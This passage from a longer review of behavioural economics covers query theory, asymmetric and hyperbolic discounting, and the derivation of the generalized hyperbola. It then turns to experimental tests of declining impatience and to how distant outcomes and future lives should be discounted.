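Query theory proposes a mental process behind people's choices, which neither version of reference dependence does. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan first developed it to explain why owners value their possessions so highly. According to the theory, people decide by asking themselves for reasons to choose each option, one option at a time, starting with the one they will get if they do nothing. The reasons they find first make it harder to recall reasons for the other option, so the default ends up with more support.

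Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, tested this with Amazon gift certificates, one of which they paid out. Some people expected $50 today and could wait three months for more, while others expected $75 in three months and could take less today. In the first experiment, 176 volunteers typed out their thoughts before choosing. Those considering a delay listed reasons for taking the certificate immediately earlier than those considering speeding it up, and such reasons made up 39 per cent of their thoughts, compared with 28 per cent in the other group. The delay group's answers implied that a dollar in a year is worth 34 cents today, compared with 57 cents for the other group.

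The thoughts in that experiment might have been justifications for a decision already made, so in a second experiment, with 112 people, Weber and colleagues told participants which reasons to list first. When people listed reasons for the default first, a dollar in a year was worth 28 cents to those facing a delay and 63 cents to those who could speed things up. When they listed reasons for the alternative first, the values were 41 and 48 cents, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The reported test statistics imply that the gap shrank by about 2.6 standard errors, which is decent evidence that the order made a difference. The loss of significance alone would not have shown this.

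Appelt and colleagues extended the test to losses, using a hypothetical parking fine alongside the gift certificate. Their first study had 607 usable participants and found the usual pattern. The average yearly rate (as simple interest) was 129 per cent for delaying the certificate and 99 per cent for speeding it up, compared with 0 per cent for delaying the fine and 58 per cent for speeding it up. The zero means that, on average, people would pay nothing extra to put off a $50 fine for three months. So the 1992 model's prediction of negative discount rates is less of a problem for payments than for receipts.

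People's thoughts explained much less of the effect of the delay or speedup wording for the fine than for the certificate. When Appelt and colleagues controlled for how early and how often people thought of reasons to act now, the effect fell by about two thirds for the certificate but only from 0.30 to 0.26 for the fine.

In their second study, Appelt and colleagues reversed the order of reasons, and the asymmetry was no longer statistically significant for either gains or losses. This evidence is limited because they excluded 338 of their 617 participants, 182 of them for failing an attention check, and the pattern was weaker with the careless participants included. Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, the overall asymmetry shrank by about 1.9 standard errors, and the asymmetry for the fine alone shrank by less than one. The new order also reversed the pattern in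 people's listed thoughts, so that those facing a delay now thought mostly about waiting, but it did not reverse their choices. Appelt and colleagues suggest that people silently considered the default first anyway. Reasons may also be only part of the cause.

Weber and colleagues present query theory as an explanation of how loss aversion works, so it does not compete with reference dependence. The default serves as the reference point. They reject the idea that loss aversion is simply a stronger feeling about losses, since the order in which people write down their reasons shouldn't change how much a loss hurts. If they are right, λ depends partly on how a person happens to think through a decision, and a value estimated from one kind of question may not apply to another.

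Scholten and Read's account competes with the 1992 explanation because the two differ on what people treat as lost. Query theory is compatible with either. To test which is right, Scholten and Read suggest adding to the offer to delay that the person will receive "$0 today", which draws attention to the missing money. If people treat that money as a loss, the reminder should make them less willing to wait. An extension of the tradeoff model predicts that it will make them more willing. Magen, Dweck and Gross found this greater willingness in 2008 when they added zeros to ordinary choices with no expected date.

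## Falling discount rates and outcomes decades or centuries away

The value function and the reference point leave the common difference effect unexplained. For that, Loewenstein and Prelec relied on their discount function, the generalized hyperbola:

φ(t) = (1 + αt)^(−β/α), with α and β greater than zero.

The discount function φ(t) falls at a yearly rate of β/(1 + αt). The rate starts at β, halves by t = 1/α and approaches zero as t grows. As α approaches 0, the rate stays near β for longer, and φ(t) approaches e^(−βt), the standard model with continuous compounding.

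The choice between hyperbolic and constant-rate discounting matters most for distant outcomes. Let α = β = 0.25, so that φ(t) = 1/(1 + 0.25t) and an outcome a year away has a weight of 0.8. A constant rate that gives the same weight at one year multiplies the weight by 0.8 every year. At 10 years, the hyperbolic weight is 0.29 and the constant-rate weight is 0.11. At 100 years, they are 1/26 and about one in five billion. If value is proportional to money, losing $40 million in a century is equivalent to losing about $1.5 million today under the hyperbolic function, and less than one cent under the constant rate.

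### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a person is indifferent between x now and a larger sum y after a delay t, so v(x) = φ(t)·v(y). Now put off the smaller sum by s. Under constant discounting, the person stays indifferent if the larger sum also moves back by s. A person who shows the common difference effect would then prefer the larger sum, so it has to move back further to restore indifference. Loewenstein and Prelec assumed that its new delay is a linear function of s, namely t + ks, where k depends on the two sums. Then v(x)·φ(s) = v(y)·φ(t + ks), and combining this with the first equation gives

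φ(t + ks) = φ(s)·φ(t).

With the numbers above, $100 now is as good as $125 in one year. If the $100 moves to year four, the $125 has to move to year six for the two to remain equally good.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami objected that this assumption cannot produce the generalized hyperbola. They put the hyperbola into the equation and found that k = 1 + αt. So k depends on t, they argued, and cannot depend on x and y as Loewenstein and Prelec had written. They replaced the assumption with one that sets the new delay at s + t + αst from the start.

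Their algebra is right, but the objection does not follow from it. For any one person, the two sums determine t, because t is the delay at which φ(t) equals v(x)/v(y). So if k depends on t, it also depends on the sums.

The original assumption also appears to be strong enough to give the formula. The product φ(s)·φ(t) is the same whichever way round s and t go, and φ takes each value at only one date. Writing k as a function of t, this means that

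t + k(t)·s = s + k(s)·t, and therefore (k(t) − 1)/t = (k(s) − 1)/s.

This holds for all positive s and t, so both sides must equal a constant α, which gives k(t) = 1 + αt. In *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions* (2014), al-Nowaihi and Dhami proved the symmetry this step relies on. Ericson and Noor proved an equivalent result in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference* (2022): if the new delay is linear and one discount function applies to all sums, that function must be either exponential or a generalized hyperbola.

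The equation is now φ(s + t + αst) = φ(s)·φ(t). Since 1 + α(s + t + αst) equals (1 + αs)(1 + αt), if φ is written as a function of 1 + αt, multiplying two inputs multiplies the outputs. Among decreasing functions, only negative powers do this, which gives φ(t) = (1 + αt)^(−β/α). The derivation needs linearity because the common difference effect alone does not produce the formula, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2006) showed in *A note on generalized hyperbolic discounting*.

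### Do discount rates fall with delay?

Thaler's students compared money now with money later, so a longer delay was also a longer interval between the two payments. Their yearly discount rates may have fallen with delay because people discount later years less, as the 1992 model assumes. The fall could also be due to subadditivity, which means that people discount a long interval less per year than a short one, whenever it starts. Suppose an outcome retains 80 per cent of its value to someone over any single year, and 53 per cent over any four-year interval judged as a whole. Their yearly rate is 22 per cent over one year and 16 per cent over four, even though they discount next year at the same rate as any later year.

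To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the starting date and the length of the interval independently. *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) did this in three choice experiments and found strong subadditivity but no evidence of declining impatience. *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* (Read and Roelofsma, 2003) found subadditivity again when people filled in amounts, along with weak evidence that patience increases with delay.

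Scholten and Read reviewed such studies in *Discounting by Intervals* (2006) and found that the starting date had an effect in some experiments but not in others. Where it had an effect, one of the payments was immediate. In the clearest example, by Keren and Roelofsma, 82 per cent of people chose 100 guilders now over 110 in four weeks, but only 37 per cent chose the 100 when both dates were 26 weeks later. These results are good evidence that people put a premium on immediate money, but much weaker evidence that the discount rate keeps falling for years afterwards.

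Interval length made a difference in every relevant study Scholten and Read found, though not always in the same direction. Their own experiments showed the reverse of subadditivity over very short intervals. Interval length can also make people's choices circular. Roelofsma and Read offered 7 guilders in one week, 8 in two, 9 in four and 10 in seven. In the most common cycle, people chose the earlier payment from each neighbouring pair but preferred the 10 guilders to the 7. No discount function that depends only on the delay from today can produce that cycle, so Scholten and Read proposed one that also depends on the interval between the payments.

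Ericson and Noor avoided having to measure v by holding the sums fixed and varying only the dates. They asked 100 Americans how much longer they would wait for a $100 gift certificate than for a smaller one. Their results cover only 40 of these people, because they excluded 26 for inconsistent answers and 34 who were too patient to measure. If discount rates fall, people should accept a longer extra wait when the smaller certificate is itself further off. On average they accepted 10.7 extra weeks to get $100 instead of $50 today, and 13.1 extra weeks when the $50 was 24 weeks away. When the smaller certificate was $90, the extra waits were 3.8 and 3.9 weeks. When Ericson and Noor assumed one discount function for all sums, the median estimate of α was almost zero. But they rejected that assumption for 68 per cent of people, in favour of discounting that depends on the size of the reward.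 This is a problem for both the 1992 model and the standard one, because both multiply a value by a weight that depends only on time.

### Changing one's mind

Economists often use falling discount rates to explain why people abandon their plans. Someone who applies the same curve afresh each day may plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, tested this by asking the same people more than once. In their first experiment, 128 people answered on four consecutive Tuesdays, choosing between payments such as £20 within a day and £21 a week later. Comparing each immediate choice with earlier choices between the same payments, they counted 44 switches to the sooner payment and 42 to the later one. In the second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 gift certificate in three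 weeks and a $21 one in five weeks, then chose again when the $20 certificate was available within the hour. Nineteen people switched to the sooner certificate and 20 to the later one.

On the first Tuesday, 47 per cent of people took the sooner payment when it was immediate, compared with 38 or 39 per cent when it was at least a week away. So they showed a modest common difference effect on a single day without becoming less patient as payment approached. One can occur without the other for ordinary reasons. To adapt an example from the paper, a boy who needs a present for his girlfriend in three weeks may prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks, and still be happy to wait for the larger sum next year.

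Earlier studies that asked people to choose twice got conflicting results. In Ainslie and Haendel's study of patients in a substance abuse programme, 26 of 30 switches were towards the sooner payment. Sayman and Öncüler found the opposite with business students, who made 66 of their 95 switches towards the later payment. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment with food, 70 of 75 switches were from fruit to junk food. Read, Frederick and Airoldi suggest that seeing or smelling food arouses a desire for it, which would explain the switches without a discount function.

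These results are stronger evidence against the generalized hyperbola as a theory of self-control than as a description of choices made on one day. The 1992 anomalies concern choices made on one day.

### Rules of thumb and hard sums

In *“Economics and Psychology”?* (2003), Ariel Rubinstein argued that experiments can reject falling discount rates as easily as constant ones. He asked one group of students to choose between $467 in June 2004 and $607.07 in June 2005, and 55 per cent chose to wait. He asked another group to choose between $467 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 a day later, and 54 per cent refused to wait. Someone whose discount rate falls with delay, and who won't wait a day for 39 cents that far in the future, should not wait a year from an earlier date for 365 times as much, or $142.35. The first group was offered only $140.07 for waiting. But the majorities were slim and different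 people answered the two questions, so the results imply only that at least 9 per cent or so would have made both choices.

A second experiment gives better evidence because some students answered both of its questions. Most students preferred $997 in November to $1,000 in December, but only a third preferred four payments of $997 to four payments of $1,000 that each came a month later. Of the 81 who answered both, 19 chose the earlier single payment but the later series, which falling rates rule out, and 6 did the reverse. Rubinstein thinks that people look for similarities. Ten years and eleven years seem alike, so people choose the larger sum, whereas today and next year seem different. When the sums look alike, as $467.00 and $467.39 do, people choose the earlier date.

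Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, attribute the falling rate to mistakes. The pattern was strongest among people who made inconsistent choices or were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the task more complex. The best evidence comes from tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. Almost the same pattern appeared there, so time preference cannot be the cause in those tasks. A person might therefore have a constant discount rate and still give answers that fit a hyperbola, because they do not work out what compounding implies. The experiments with interest rates in the wording, where people became less patient at longer delays, also suggest that how people calculate matters a lot.

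### From a few years to a century

Even a curve that fits people's choices about money is weak evidence about outcomes a century away. The table compares four discount functions. The quasi-hyperbolic function cuts the value of any delayed outcome by a fixed proportion, then discounts it at a constant rate. The constant-sensitivity function comes from *The Fragility of Time* (2007), by Jane Ebert and Drazen Prelec. The weights from the first three functions match each other at one year and at ten.

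| Discount function | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized hyperbola | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1 in 26 |
| Constant-sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.29 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 0.80 | 0.29 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Constant rate | 0.80 | 0.11 | about 1 in 5 billion |

Between one and ten years, the first three formulas never differ by more than seven percentage points, a gap that is hard to detect because people's answers are noisy. At 100 years, the highest of the three values is about 4,000 times the lowest, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of formula.

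Ebert and Prelec's function is φ(t) = exp(−(at)^b), where a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to time. When b is 1, discounting is constant. When b is close to 0, a person gives the present full weight and every later date much the same lower weight. In four experiments, mostly with students, b was always well below 1 and easy to change. The first asked 309 students what an $80 prize would be worth to them after delays of a day to a year. The answers implied a b of 0.35 among students who considered a single delay and 0.57 among those who considered all five. In another experiment, 100 students rated restaurant certificates. Those with only one minute had a b of 0.27, compared with 0.60 for those with no time limit. Drawing attention to dates with instructions or rows of slash marks also raised b, but drawing attention to sums of money did not.

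Paying more attention to time made people value near outcomes more and distant ones less. Ebert and Prelec define the "far future" as anything beyond 1/a, and their longest delay was 18 months. If 1/a is two years, the weight at 100 years is about 1 in 50 with a b of 0.35 and about 1 in 11,000 with a b of 0.57. So asking about one delay or five could change the weight by a factor of about 200, if the curve held for that long. People also discount less when they see an end date, such as 3 April, than when they see a wait of 80 days. Bröder and Krauß (2026) discuss this finding in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*.

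### Future lives

A person who turns down $550 next year for a smaller sum today may need the money now, doubt that the $550 will arrive or dislike waiting. None of these is a reason to care less about someone who will be born in 2100. The person choosing will never receive the benefit, and the person born in 2100 will not have to wait for it. The choice is about how to divide benefits between people, so the rate at which people discount their own money need not apply.

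Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households about saving lives now or in the future, and published the results in 1994. The median respondent considered saving one life today as good as saving 6 lives in 25 years or 45 lives in 100 years. These answers imply yearly discount rates of about 7 and 4 per cent, so the rate falls here too. The hyperbola in the table would give 7 and 26 lives. The generalized hyperbola has two free parameters and can match both medians exactly, so fitting them is a weak test of the model. Respondents might also favour the present programme because they expect medicine to save the future people anyway, rather than because they value future lives less.

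Shane Frederick found in 2003 that people's preference for saving lives now rather than in the future depended heavily on how they were asked. Several other ways of asking produced little or no such preference. This is a serious problem for using surveys to infer a public discount rate for lives. Most people have probably never thought about how many deaths in 2100 equal one today, and they may construct an answer from whatever the question brings to mind.

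### Large losses in the distant future

The 1992 model implies that large losses keep more of their weight over time than small ones, because the value function is more elastic for them. If φ is 1/26 at 100 years, a loss a century away is as bad as a loss today 1/37 its size when elasticity is 0.9, and about 1/130 its size when elasticity is 0.67. This difference is much smaller than the differences between discount functions in the table.

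There is decent evidence that the sign effect extends beyond money over shorter periods. David Hardisty and Elke Weber reported three studies in 2009, with hypothetical outcomes that took effect immediately or after one or ten years. People discounted gains more than losses whether the outcomes concerned money, the environment or health. They discounted money and the environment at similar rates, but health gains more steeply and health losses less steeply than either. These delays are much shorter than a century, and the participants could expect to be alive to experience the outcomes.

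There is less reason to expect the size effect to hold. Experiments already disagree about whether people discount large losses less than small ones, even for bills due within months. Dread, one proposed explanation, should matter less when strangers will bear the loss after the person choosing has died. The value function also creates a difficulty when losses are deaths, because an elasticity of 0.9 makes ten times as many deaths only about eight times as bad. A model that gives large distant losses more weight through a lower discount rate therefore also gives each additional death less weight.

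### How people should discount

Experiments on choice cannot settle how much weight distant outcomes ought to have. Even if nearly everyone surveyed preferred saving people alive today to saving people in the future, the future people who would lose out could not take part in the survey.

Risk can justify a falling discount rate without any error or impatience. Suppose a benefit may fail to arrive, with the same chance of failure every year, but that chance is unknown. If the possible failure rates follow a gamma distribution with mean β and variance αβ, the probability that the benefit survives to time t is exactly (1 + αt)^(−β/α), which is Loewenstein and Prelec's formula. The discount rate falls because a benefit that survives for decades probably had a low failure rate from the start. This argument justifies discounting a benefit for the risk that it never arrives, but it doesn't justify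 valuing people less because they live later.

Constant discounting is consistent, but Ebert and Prelec point out that at any sizeable rate it also lets people ignore the distant future. They suggest that some insensitivity to time may be worth having if it protects long-term goals, even though it leads to preference reversals. Those reversals can be costly. A government that used the hyperbola above might approve a project that costs $100 million in year 25 and returns $120 million in year 26, because a year's delay that far away reduces value today by only about 3 per cent. If the government restarted the curve in year 25, the reduction would be 20 per cent and it would cancel the project. A government whose falling rate came from uncertainty about risk would go ahead, because 25 years without a failure are evidence that the risk is low.
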